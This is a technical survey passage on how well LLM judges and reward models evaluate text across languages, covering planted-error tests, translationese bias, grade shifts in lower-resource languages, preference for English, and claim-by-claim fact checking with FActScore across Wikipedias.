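The grammar scores also cannot measure the gap between English and other languages, because the test sentences differ by language. Nearly all models scored at or below chance in Japanese and Polish, while most scored above it in Kinyarwanda, but this does not show that they are better at Kinyarwanda.

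### Whether writing and judging are separate abilities

Burkert and colleagues argue that writing a language fluently and judging it are different abilities. For part of their evidence, they used a second task in which each model translated 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three judge models then compared the two English versions, so they did not have to read languages such as Fijian. The judges' average grades correlated with human annotators' grades at 0.78, with no drop for low-resource languages.

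The translation and grammar tasks do not appear to measure a single ability, since scores on the two correlated at only 0.56 across models. The GPT-5 models were among the best translators but did poorly on grammar, while Mistral's models translated badly but were in the upper half on grammar. Turning on reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, but it lowered the grammar scores of Mistral Small 4 by 0.28 and Grok 4.20 by 0.23.

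The translation task does not measure how well a model writes, because the judges saw only English and graded only meaning. A model could write the incorrect form "Thaimaaseen" in its Finnish translation, translate it back as "to Thailand" and lose no points. Burkert and colleagues also suggest that models accept some errors because native speakers often make them and they are common in the training text. A model trained on such text might well make the same errors in its own writing and also accept them when judging.

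The selection of sentences further weakens the comparison. The five models used to find difficult sentences score badly partly because the researchers chose sentences those models had got wrong, and this lowers the scores of related models too. When Burkert and colleagues left out sentences whose selection had depended on Meta's panel model, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others. This distortion can reduce the correlation between the two tasks even if the underlying abilities are closely linked.

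A direct test would have linguists check each model's own writing for the constructions it misjudges. Until someone does this, the results support only the narrower claim that a model may translate well but still miss difficult grammatical errors. This is reason enough not to choose a judge by how well it writes or translates.

### Human text against its back-translation

Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges prefer translationese to human writing. They took a human text, translated it into another language and back with NLLB-200-3.3B, and had a judge choose between the original and the result. The two versions differed in length by no more than 5 percent. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and only verdicts that stayed the same counted:

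bias = pairs in which the machine version won both times / pairs in which the same version won both times

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and reaches the same verdict in both orders for 80. If it chose the machine version in 50 of these, the bias is 50 / 80 = 62.5 percent. This score excludes the other 20 pairs, so their number is worth reporting too. A judge with only eight consistent verdicts, five of them for the machine version, would get the same score.

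Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o showed little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. They used reading tests from Belebele, a dataset that human translators produced in 122 languages. The "human" version in most languages was therefore itself a translation, so this test compares human with machine translation more than it compares native writing with translationese.

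They give detailed figures for a harder test, in which the version that should lose also contains a small factual or logical error. The table shows the bias of their Qwen3 judge before special training, on Belebele and on Aya, a collection of instructions and answers.

| Dataset | High-resource languages | Medium-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 9.1% | 11.1% | 27.2% |
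| Belebele | 8.1% | 9.1% | 12.6% |

The highest figure was for Yoruba on Aya, where 47.2 percent of the judge's stable verdicts went to the faulty version, compared with 4.5 percent for English. This is a serious failure, but it does not show a preference for machine translation. A judge that could not read Yoruba and guessed would choose the faulty version about 50 percent of the time, and all of this judge's figures on the two datasets are below that.

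It is also unclear how much the harder test measures a reaction to translationese. In the published Chinese examples from Aya and from XL-Sum, a set of news summaries, the faulty version is the human text with a few words changed. That version has no translated wording to mislead a judge, so a judge that chose it would have missed a factual error for some other reason.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is closeness to English inside the model. They compared the model's internal representation of each text with its average representation of English, layer by layer, and found that machine versions won more often when they were closer to English than the human versions were. The second is predictability. They measured how surprising each text was to the model, given an English translation:

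surprisal = −(1/T) × Σ log P(word t | English translation, preceding words)

T is the number of tokens, which the formula treats as words. The machine versions that won tended to have lower surprisal than their human counterparts. Both findings are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot trace the bias to particular training data. They also trained a judge to rely less on these two signals.

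### What planted faults leave out

Planted faults are often cruder than the mistakes models now make. Few current chatbots would attach a question to an unrelated passage, but many might choose a slightly foreign-sounding idiom or give a date one year off. In the M-GATE results, GPT-5.5 looked almost useless on one set of sentences and very good on another, which shows how much depends on the choice of faults. Neither score can be used to predict how many errors it would catch in a chatbot's Finnish answers, because the mix of easy and difficult errors there is unknown.

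The format also makes the judge's task easier. When two answers differ only in "Tanzania" and "Kenya", the difference shows which fact to check. A judge could pick the right answer and still give the Kenya version full marks when it sees that version alone. Real answers often have several faults, so the judge may have to weigh a factual error in one against clumsy grammar in the other, which a test with one planted fault per pair does not measure.

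A poor result is therefore more informative than a good one. A judge that cannot tell coherent Amharic text from scrambled text is unfit to grade Amharic, but one that passes this test may still miss most real errors.

Son and colleagues checked whether models that do well on the MM-Eval pairs also do well in practical use. They had five reward models each pick the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The models' MM-Eval scores explained 85 percent of the variance in how well they chose, while their scores on RewardBench and M-RewardBench explained almost none. But the test covered only five models and only mathematics, so the result is weak evidence that MM-Eval scores predict how well a judge would grade the fluency of an answer in Swahili.

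## The same content judged in many languages

A judge can pick the better answer in every planted-error pair and still grade one language more generously than another, because both answers in a pair are normally in the same language. To check for this, researchers use parallel content, the same question and answer in several languages. Suppose a professional translates a correct English answer about Kilimanjaro into Swahili, Finnish and Hindi, and a judge gives the English version a 5, the Swahili a 3, the Finnish a 4 and the Hindi a 5. The facts are identical, so the differences must come from the judge or the translations.

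This method needs no human grades, so researchers can use it in dozens of languages. But it measures a judge's consistency, not its accuracy. A judge that accepts the wrong answer "Kenya" in all four languages would be perfectly consistent, and so would one that gives every text a 5 regardless of quality.

### Agreement across 25 languages

Fu and Liu tested five judges on parallel datasets for reading questions, school mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. The datasets cover 25 languages in total, although the dialogue set has only four. The judges graded the datasets' reference answers, not answers by models. Reference answers are supposed to be correct, so an ideal judge would accept them all or give each a 5.

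To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa. They put the average at about 0.3. The values they publish for each judge and task are lower than that, with an average of 0.24 for correct/incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Only GPT-4o comes close to 0.3:

| Judge | Average kappa, correct/incorrect | Average kappa, grades 1 to 5 |
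|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Kappa can be misleading here, because some judges accepted nearly everything. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 97.7 percent of the reference answers to reading questions, so its verdicts in any two languages would match on about 95 percent of questions by chance. They actually matched on about 96 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.14. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted 65.6 percent of them, and its verdicts in two languages matched on only about 79 percent. GPT-4o therefore changed its verdict with the language more often, despite its higher kappa. GPT-3.5 Turbo's kappa is low mainly because the few answers it rejected were mostly different ones in each language.

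Verdicts in European languages agreed best with those in English. On reading questions, Cohen's kappa between English and German or Spanish ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics questions in Telugu, it was as low as 0.002 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is no better than chance. Fu and Liu advise caution with any judge's results in low-resource languages.

They also conclude that neither a larger model nor multilingual training directly improves consistency. Qwen 2.5's consistency showed no steady trend between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and on translations the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use, was about as consistent as Qwen 2.5 72B with fewer than half the parameters. This evidence is weaker, because the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of multilingual training.

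With a general rubric, asking GPT-4o for a short explanation with the grade raised its kappa slightly, from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading questions and from 0.11 to 0.13 on translations. A more detailed rubric did not help.

### Higher grades in Hindi than in English

Low agreement does not show which languages get higher grades. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared average grades in 23 languages, using RewardBench and its translated version, M-RewardBench. They describe the translations as fully human, but Google Translate produced them.

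Four judge models (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) graded answers from 1 to 5. Four reward models gave the same answers numerical scores, which Zhou, Resck and colleagues converted to a common scale. They had all eight models grade only the worse answer of each pair, because scores for the worse answers varied more, while many of the better ones were close to the top of the scale.

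Hindi got the highest average grade from the four judges, 3.71, followed by Greek (3.51) and Persian (3.50). English got 3.25, French 3.23 and Italian 3.20. The full range is about half a point, but the 22 languages other than Hindi are within 0.31 points of one another.

The reward models gave Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi the highest scores and English the lowest. Zhou, Resck and colleagues measured each language's resources by its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The rank correlation between this share and the average reward score was −0.81, so languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. One exception was Indonesian, which has far less web text than English but scored nearly as low.

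Two newer judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, also showed this pattern. Their average scores for the highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by 0.55 to 1.28 points on the two categories tested, difficult chat questions and safety.

The researchers translated the judge models' instructions as well as the answers, so a grade might change because the instructions read differently in Hindi. This cannot explain the result for the reward models, which received no instructions.

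### Why accurate comparisons can hide unequal pass rates

A shift of this kind does not show up when a judge compares two answers in the same language. In simplified form,

score = quality of the answer + shift for the language

Both answers in a pair get the same shift in score, so it cancels out when the judge compares them, but it can change which answers pass when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score.

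Suppose a judge scores ten pairs of answers, each with a better and a worse answer. The worse answers score 1 to 10 in English, one at each score. The judge adds 4 points to every answer in Ukrainian, so the same worse answers score 5 to 14. The better answer scores one point higher than the worse one in nine pairs and one point lower in the tenth, so the judge's pairwise accuracy is 90 percent in both languages. If the developer sets the threshold at 7.5, the median of all 20 scores for the worse answers, three of the ten worse answers pass in English and seven pass in Ukrainian, a gap of 40 percentage points.

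The measured gaps are about as large. With the threshold at the median, the four reward models' pass rates for the most and least favoured languages differed by an average of 43 points on difficult chat questions, 37 on safety, 34 on ordinary chat and 20 on reasoning. Zhou, Resck and colleagues present the 43-point gap together with pairwise accuracy above 90 percent, but their accuracy table covers only ordinary chat and safety, not the difficult chat questions where that gap was measured. Only one of the eight evaluators in the table averages more than 90 percent, and the others average between 80 and 88.5 percent. Where accuracy was above 95 percent, the gap still reached 34 points.

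The clearest example is the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on the safety questions. Its pairwise accuracy was 93 percent in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian, but 23 percent of the worse answers passed in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian. One of the questions was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both languages, the model correctly preferred an answer that challenged the premise to one that accepted it. The answer that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English and failed, but scored 3.57 in Ukrainian and passed.

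Subtracting each language's average shift from its scores reduced the gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points, averaged over all the reward models and categories, so most of the gap behaves like a fixed bonus for the language. The rest may arise because scores were more spread out in English than in Persian, Turkish or Hindi, and because some answers gained or lost more than others when translated. With only about 100 answers per language and category, some difference between the highest and lowest of 23 languages would also appear by chance.

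### How far uncertainty explains the shift

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a model gives higher scores in a language in which it is less proficient because it represents good text less precisely there, and so applies a lower standard. To test this, they summed the surprisal of each answer's tokens under the model on which the reward model was built, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used the average per token.

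Languages with higher total surprisal also had higher average scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when the four reward models were pooled. The pattern was less consistent across the 16 individual combinations of reward model and category. Nine showed a statistically significant positive correlation, and one showed a significant negative correlation.

Total surprisal also depends heavily on the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but surprisal per token was almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Nearly all of the difference must therefore come from the token counts, roughly 280 in Hebrew and 110 in English. A reward model that just gave higher scores to longer token sequences would produce the same correlation. The values per token also look too high. A model that assigned equal probability to each of Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would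 average about 12, so the calculation may contain an error.

Other measures of uncertainty, which don't use token probabilities, show the same pattern. When Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged an answer five times, each model's judgments varied more in meaning in the languages that got higher grades (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.65).

But uncertainty is only part of the explanation. Adding the language to a statistical model that already included total surprisal improved its predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations. The two effects varied in size between reward models. On difficult chat questions, surprisal alone explained 16.1 percent of the variation in BTRM-Qwen-2-7B's scores, and language alone explained 4.0 percent. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.4 and 16.5 percent.

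If uncertainty by itself raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. On the difficult chat questions, in all 23 languages, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B gave more surprising answers higher scores, but URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B gave them lower scores.

### Choosing between two answers

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied pairwise comparison instead. They used MMMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, translated into 14 languages by professional translators. The judge had to choose the better of two answers, one correct and one wrong. They tested GPT-5.1, two Qwen3 models, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya Expanse 32B, Prometheus 2 8x7B and M-Prometheus 14B as judges on 11,478 questions per language.

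When both options were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The amount of training text does not fully explain this order, because the judges did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which have more text on the web. Similarity to English may also matter. The gap in accuracy between English and the other languages was largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics, and smallest in mathematics and engineering, where formulas and numbers look much the same in every language.

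These results are weaker evidence of how well judges assess fluency or long answers, because the options are usually short and choosing the correct one requires knowledge of the subject. When a judge makes an error in Yoruba, it may have misread the text or failed to recall a fact that it would have recalled in English.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues then put one option in English and the other in another language, and told the judges to ignore the language. They measured the preference for English as

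preference for English = accuracy when the correct answer is in English − accuracy when the correct answer is in the other language

If a judge is right 85 percent of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70 percent when it is in Swahili, its preference for English is 15 percentage points. When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer to the answer in most other languages. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always preferred English, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the language of the question, and other judges' preferences varied by language.

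A developer would normally want a judge to prefer answers in the language of the question, because an English answer to a Swahili question fails on language fidelity. The preference for English is more worrying, especially if a developer compares a model that answers in Swahili with one that switches to English.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested whether judges prefer English simply because they find it more predictable. They measured predictability with perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, which is lower for more predictable text. The judges tended to choose the option with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation in preference.

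M-Prometheus favoured an English option more strongly over a Chinese one than over another English one, even when the difference in perplexity was the same. Adding language to the statistical model improved its predictions most for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. Part of this improvement may come from errors in the perplexity figures, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the options to match each judge's style and nobody checked all the rewritten versions by hand.

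### English, Chinese and a mixture

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) compared judgments in English and Chinese on all 419 items of LLMBar, an English benchmark in which one of two answers objectively follows an instruction better. GPT-4.1 mini translated each item into Chinese and also wrote a version that mixed the two languages, as people often do when they write about technical subjects. Four judges compared each pair of answers in both orders.

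| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixed | Verdicts changed, Chinese | Verdicts changed, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 73.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |

In the table's accuracy figures, a tie counts as half correct. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that differed from the English verdict on the same item, with the answers in the same order.

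Some of these changes would probably happen even if the language stayed the same. Yin did not test how many verdicts change when the English text is reworded. Swapping the order of the answers, which should not matter either, changed an average of 12.1 percent of verdicts in English, 14.9 percent in Chinese and 18.1 percent in the mixed version.

But the judges lost more correct verdicts than they gained, which instability alone does not explain. Based on the published figures, about 10 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts went from right to wrong in Chinese, and only about 4 percent went from wrong to right.

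The translations may have caused some of the losses. GPT-4.1 mini was told to preserve every mistake in the worse answer, but it may have corrected some by accident. An automatic check flagged 19 items with large changes in length or in the numbers they contained. Without these items, 9.1 to 13.8 percent of verdicts still changed, but no bilingual reader checked whether the remaining translations kept the original meaning.

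Yin also showed the judges an English answer next to its own Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini called a tie in 93 to 98 percent of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 82 percent. When they chose a winner, all four picked Chinese more often than English. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked Chinese in 15.0 percent of cases and English in 2.6 percent. A judge can therefore be more accurate in English without preferring English answers.

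### Rankings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian instead of translating answers. The instructions and the mix of industries and problems were the same in each language. GPT-5-mini then graded 100 conversations per model and language, and the researchers compared how it ranked the six models in each language.

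They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six models make 15 pairs, so one reversed pair gives a tau of (14 − 1) / 15 ≈ 0.87. For grammar, readability and fluency, tau was at least 0.70 between any two of the three languages. For coherence, Chung and Freienthal report values near or below zero. They conclude that developers can compare grammar and fluency grades across these languages, but not coherence grades.

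The evidence for the problem with coherence is doubtful. The main text gives a tau of −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian, while the appendix gives 0.28. Neither value fits the paper's average grades, which put the six models in almost the same order in all three languages. Only one of the 15 pairs of models changes order between any two languages. The three best models scored between 2.89 and 2.99 out of 3 in every language, so their order depends on tiny differences.

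A change in the ranking would not necessarily be an error by the judge either. The conversations are new texts in each language, so a model may really write more coherent Finnish than Hungarian. Chung and Freienthal argue that automatic measures found similar content in all three languages, but acknowledge that these measures could miss differences in coherence.

Stable fluency rankings do not show that GPT-5-mini notices unnatural wording as native speakers do, because it could miss such wording in all three languages and still rank the models consistently. Three Estonian speakers who read 100 of the conversations found most of them logical but unnatural. For example, one agent introduced himself with "Harald siin", a literal translation of "Harald here", where an Estonian would more likely say "Mina olen Harald" ("I am Harald").

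When a native speaker translated the judge's prompt into Estonian in the study, the average grades changed by at most 0.11 points. This makes it less likely that translated instructions caused the half-point differences in the 23-language study, although the result comes from only one judge and one language.

### Do low-resource languages get higher or lower grades?

Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that judges gave higher grades in languages with less data, and Hada and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 graded too high compared with native speakers. But Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite four studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give lower grades to low-resource languages. Much of this disagreement may come from differences in what the judges were grading.

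| Study | Texts | Result in languages other than English |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Liu | Correct reference answers | Less agreement with English verdicts, especially in low-resource languages |
| Son and colleagues | Good and scrambled reading tests | With fewer resources, lower grades for good tests and higher grades for scrambled ones |
| Zhou, Resck and colleagues | The worse answer of each pair | Higher grades in languages with less web text |
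| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | One correct and one wrong exam option | Fewer correct choices, and often a preference for English |
| Yin | An English answer and its Chinese translation | Mostly ties, otherwise more often Chinese |

A judge that reads a language poorly will miss both strengths and faults, so its grades should move towards the grade it usually gives, which lowers the grades of correct answers and raises those of bad ones. Fu and Liu used only correct answers, so any mistake by the judge had to lower the grade. Zhou, Resck and colleagues used only the worse answers, where overlooking a fault raises the grade. Son and colleagues used both good and bad texts, and their results fit this explanation best.

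The figures from the 23-language study only partly support the idea that scores drift towards a usual value. If they do, the lowest scores should rise the most. We can check this because the worse answers scored much lower in some categories than in others.

| Category | Judges, English | Judges, Hindi | Reward models, English | Reward models, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 3.72 | 4.14 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
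| Reasoning | 3.37 | 3.70 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Difficult chat | 3.33 | 4.08 | −0.82 | 0.48 |
| Safety | 2.59 | 2.91 | −2.15 | −1.02 |

The reward models show this pattern. Their scores rose by more than a point in the two categories where English scored lowest, and by less than half a point in the other two. The narrower spread of scores in Hindi, Persian and Turkish also fits it. The judge models do not show the pattern, since their grades rose by 0.32 points on safety and 0.42 on ordinary chat. They may really be more generous in Hindi. Average scores for the better answers in each language would help settle this, but Zhou, Resck and colleagues report averages only for the worse answers.

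The type of evaluator does not explain the disagreement. Judge models and reward models both gave higher scores to the worse answers in languages with less data, and the scores of both moved towards the middle in the tests by Son and colleagues. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was tested in both studies and showed both patterns.

Translation loss is a more plausible reason for lower grades than for higher ones, since a poor translation makes a good answer worse. A poor translation may also hide a fault in a bad answer, but if that explained the higher grades, the judge models should have scored Italian and French, which are also translations, clearly above English, and they scored them slightly below it.

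Translation can still distort results in the languages with the least data. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared a judge's grades for answers in their original language with its grades for their English translations. The two sets of grades had similar distributions in most languages but differed somewhat in Zulu. The comparison cannot show whether the translation lost information or the judge read Zulu poorly. Even where the distributions were similar, individual answers may have received different grades.

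The choice between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison seems to affect which language a judge favours. When Aya Expanse 32B graded answers one at a time, it gave the worse answers higher grades in Hindi than in English in all four categories. But when Zhou, Luo and colleagues had it choose between an English answer and one in another language, it usually preferred English. The two tests also used different texts, so the format may not be the only cause, but a developer cannot use a judge's average grades to predict which language it will favour in a direct comparison.

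The studies also mean different things by "low-resource". The 23 languages that Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested all have a substantial amount of text, and the highest-scoring included Hindi, Greek and Hebrew. Their results do not show whether judges are also generous in Swahili or Yoruba, where Zhou, Luo and colleagues found the least accurate choices.

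## Checking facts claim by claim against sources

A judge model can accept the same wrong answer in every language. To find such errors, researchers split an answer into small statements and check each one against a source, usually Wikipedia. A judge model still does most of the checking, but it only has to decide whether a passage supports a statement, so it doesn't need to know the fact itself.

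### The FActScore procedure

The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who developed it on English biographies. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each hold one piece of information.
2. A search program finds passages in the source that may bear on each claim.
3. A judge model reads the claim with these passages and decides whether they support it.
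4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

Checking whole sentences would be too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40 percent of them mixed supported and unsupported claims.

Suppose a longer Swahili answer about Kilimanjaro contains eight claims. The English Wikipedia article supports six of them, including the height and the year of the first ascent. It contradicts the claim that the mountain is in Kenya, and it doesn't cover the claim that climbers can rent boots in the village of Marangu. The score is 6/8 = 0.75. Every claim has the same weight, so naming the wrong country lowers the score by the same amount as the unsupported claim about boots.

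The score ignores anything the answer leaves out, so a model could get 1.0 by writing one safe sentence. Some versions therefore multiply the score by a penalty if the answer has fewer than ten claims:

penalty = exp(1 − 10/n)

where n is the number of claims. For eight claims the penalty is exp(1 − 10/8) ≈ 0.78, which lowers the score from 0.75 to about 0.58. A perfect answer with five claims gets 0.37, and one with a single claim gets almost zero. The penalty may suit biographies, but not a question about which country Kilimanjaro is in.

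*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) gives the formula as exp((1 − 10)/n). With that version, a flawless answer would score 0.41 if it had ten claims and 1.0 if it had eleven, so it is probably a misprint. It would also lower the 0.58 above to 0.24, so it helps to check which formula a program uses.

Min and colleagues had freelancers label the claims in biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5 percent. The automatic version came within 2 percentage points of the human scores. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure, so a test that covers only famous subjects will overstate a model's accuracy on local ones.

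### How each step can fail in other languages

An atomic claim has to make sense by itself, which is harder when one word holds several pieces of information. The Swahili verb "waliupanda" means "they climbed it" and marks the climbers, the past tense and the mountain. The splitter has to turn this into something like "Hans Meyer and Ludwig Purtscheller climbed Kilimanjaro".

The number of claims can depend heavily on the language in which an answer is split. Chataigner and colleagues split the same answers twice with Mistral-7B, once in the original language and once after translation into English. In their low-resource languages, which include Tamil and Swahili, the average was 53 claims from the originals and 34 from the translations. In medium-resource languages such as Hindi and Persian, the originals gave fewer claims than the translations, 49 compared with 59. Mistral-7B also often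 translated the claims into English without being told to. For a short answer, such a difference in the number of claims could decide whether the penalty applies.

Larger models may be better at splitting text into claims. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 split Korean answers into claims, which native speakers found reasonably good. The researchers knew of no small open model at the time that could do this in many languages.

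Retrieval can fail even when the right passage exists. Tchaikovsky is "Tschaikowski" in German and "Chaikovski" in Spanish, so a search for one spelling will miss the others. Embedding models, which turn texts into numbers to compare their meaning, should handle this better. But *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset in English and ten African languages, reports that even the best of them are poor at finding evidence in one language for a claim in another. Health documents were harder to find than documents about culture or news.

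Many studies avoid these problems by translating the answer into English first, but this creates new errors. Swahili, for example, uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so the translation may get a person's gender wrong or change it from one sentence to the next. Shafayat and colleagues rejected Google Translate because it did not keep a person's gender consistent.

One study tested how translation affects automatic fact-checking, using English biographies that people had already fact-checked. GPT-4 translated these into eight languages, and GPT-3.5 translated them back before the automatic check. The average score stayed within 0.04 of the human score in every language. With Google Translate, the difference reached 0.09 for Chinese.

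This is good evidence that translation does little harm to average scores, but the conditions were favourable because the Swahili texts were machine translations from English, which are probably easier to translate back than text a model writes in Swahili from the start. Scores for single biographies were also much less reliable than the averages, and their errors had a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.14.

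The choice of verifier made a larger difference than translation. Mistral-7B, given a passage and asked whether a claim was true, overestimated the share of supported claims by 0.17 on average. Shafayat and colleagues added a second model, which hides each word of the claim and estimates from the passage how likely that word is. They counted a claim as supported only if both models accepted it, which reduced the average error to 0.004. The second model was not available for Korean or French, so scoring without translation was less accurate.

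Adapting the procedure to another language takes more than a translated prompt. For Spanish and Danish, *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) describes a new collection of Wikipedia articles and a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested the procedure in Chinese by having Qwen3-235B translate the original claims and source pages. It concludes that checking long answers remains difficult, especially outside English.

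### Unsupported claims are not always false

FActScore treats the claims about Kenya and the boots in the same way, although only the first is known to be false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported:

| Reason | Claims |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 13 |
| The page does not mention something it probably would if it were true | 7 |
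| The claim is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 |

Fewer than half of these claims contradicted the source directly. In one of the others, the answer listed *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's films, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Treating this as an error is reasonable if both pages are long and detailed, but a film's absence from a short article is weak evidence of an error. The annotators' mistakes typically involved facts that were missing from the person's own page, and one of these facts was on another Wikipedia page.

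Low scores in some languages may therefore reflect gaps in the source as well as errors in the answers. One remedy is to search more widely. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* checks claims against the subject's own page, then adds pages found through search and links. Another remedy is to label each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered. The Kilimanjaro answer would then have six supported claims, one contradicted and one not covered. A developer could correct the error about Kenya immediately and look for a better source on Marangu.

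### A source in English or in the language of the answer

Chataigner and colleagues compared both kinds of source. Six open models (Llama 3, Aya-23 and Qwen2, each in a small and a large version) wrote biographies of 485 people in 19 languages, and Mistral-7B checked them against Wikipedia summaries. The table shows the share of supported claims when the prompt was in the target language.

| Languages | English Wikipedia | Wikipedia in the answer's language |
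|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 69.3% | 58.5% |
| Medium-resource, such as Hindi and Persian | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 47.6% | 44.4% |

The gap in scores between English and medium-resource languages is about 10 points when answers are checked against an English source, and more than 22 when the source is in the same language as the answer. The answers are the same in both cases, so about half of the larger gap comes from how they were checked. The two checks differ in more than the source, because Mistral-7B also had to work in each language when the source was not English. Scores in Japanese and Chinese were noticeably lower only when the source was in the same language.

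Even the English Wikipedia is not a neutral standard. Chataigner and colleagues found that Wikipedias in other languages scored much lower when checked against it than it did when checked against itself. The lower scores may reflect errors in those Wikipedias, but they may also reflect correct facts that the English one lacks. The English Wikipedia scored 90 to 100 percent against itself, so the checker made some mistakes even in English.

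Article length explains part of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues checked English biographies against Wikipedia articles that GPT-3.5 had translated from other languages, and the errors were larger when the articles were shorter. For each language, they also collected 100 people with unusually long articles. Even for these people, the English articles were much longer:

| Language | Average words in its own Wikipedia, after translation | Average words in English Wikipedia |
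|---|---|---|
| French | 3,617 | 6,570 |
| Arabic | 2,829 | 5,648 |
| Bengali | 2,772 | 5,830 |
| Korean | 1,521 | 5,144 |
| Swahili | 866 | 5,003 |

When Shafayat and colleagues merged the articles from all the European languages except English, the error fell to nearly zero. Merging the articles from the Asian languages lowered it to about 0.2. Merging can't help when the subject, such as a local politician, has only one short article in one language.

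Neither study can show which source is better for local topics, because both used people whom English Wikipedia covers well. Chataigner and colleagues chose people, many of them American, who had pages in all 19 languages, and Shafayat and colleagues compared models on national leaders. Checking a Swahili answer about a ward councillor in Moshi would require a Tanzanian newspaper or government page, and a checker that used only English Wikipedia would probably mark most of the answer's correct claims as unsupported.

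### Hallucination rates across languages

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Shafayat and colleagues used their procedure to compare hallucination across nine languages in biographies of the people who led each country in 2015. The table shows, for three models of the time, the share of claims that English Wikipedia supported.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
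|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Swahili | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Chinese | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Korean | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

GPT-4 Turbo was as accurate in Swahili as in English, and less accurate in Chinese, which has far more training data than Swahili, although Shafayat and colleagues conclude that English has a consistent advantage in accuracy. The English answers did contain more correct facts, because they were longer. Short answers may also score well because they make safer claims. Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of biographies. A vague claim such as "she attended a renowned university" also counts as much as one that names the university.

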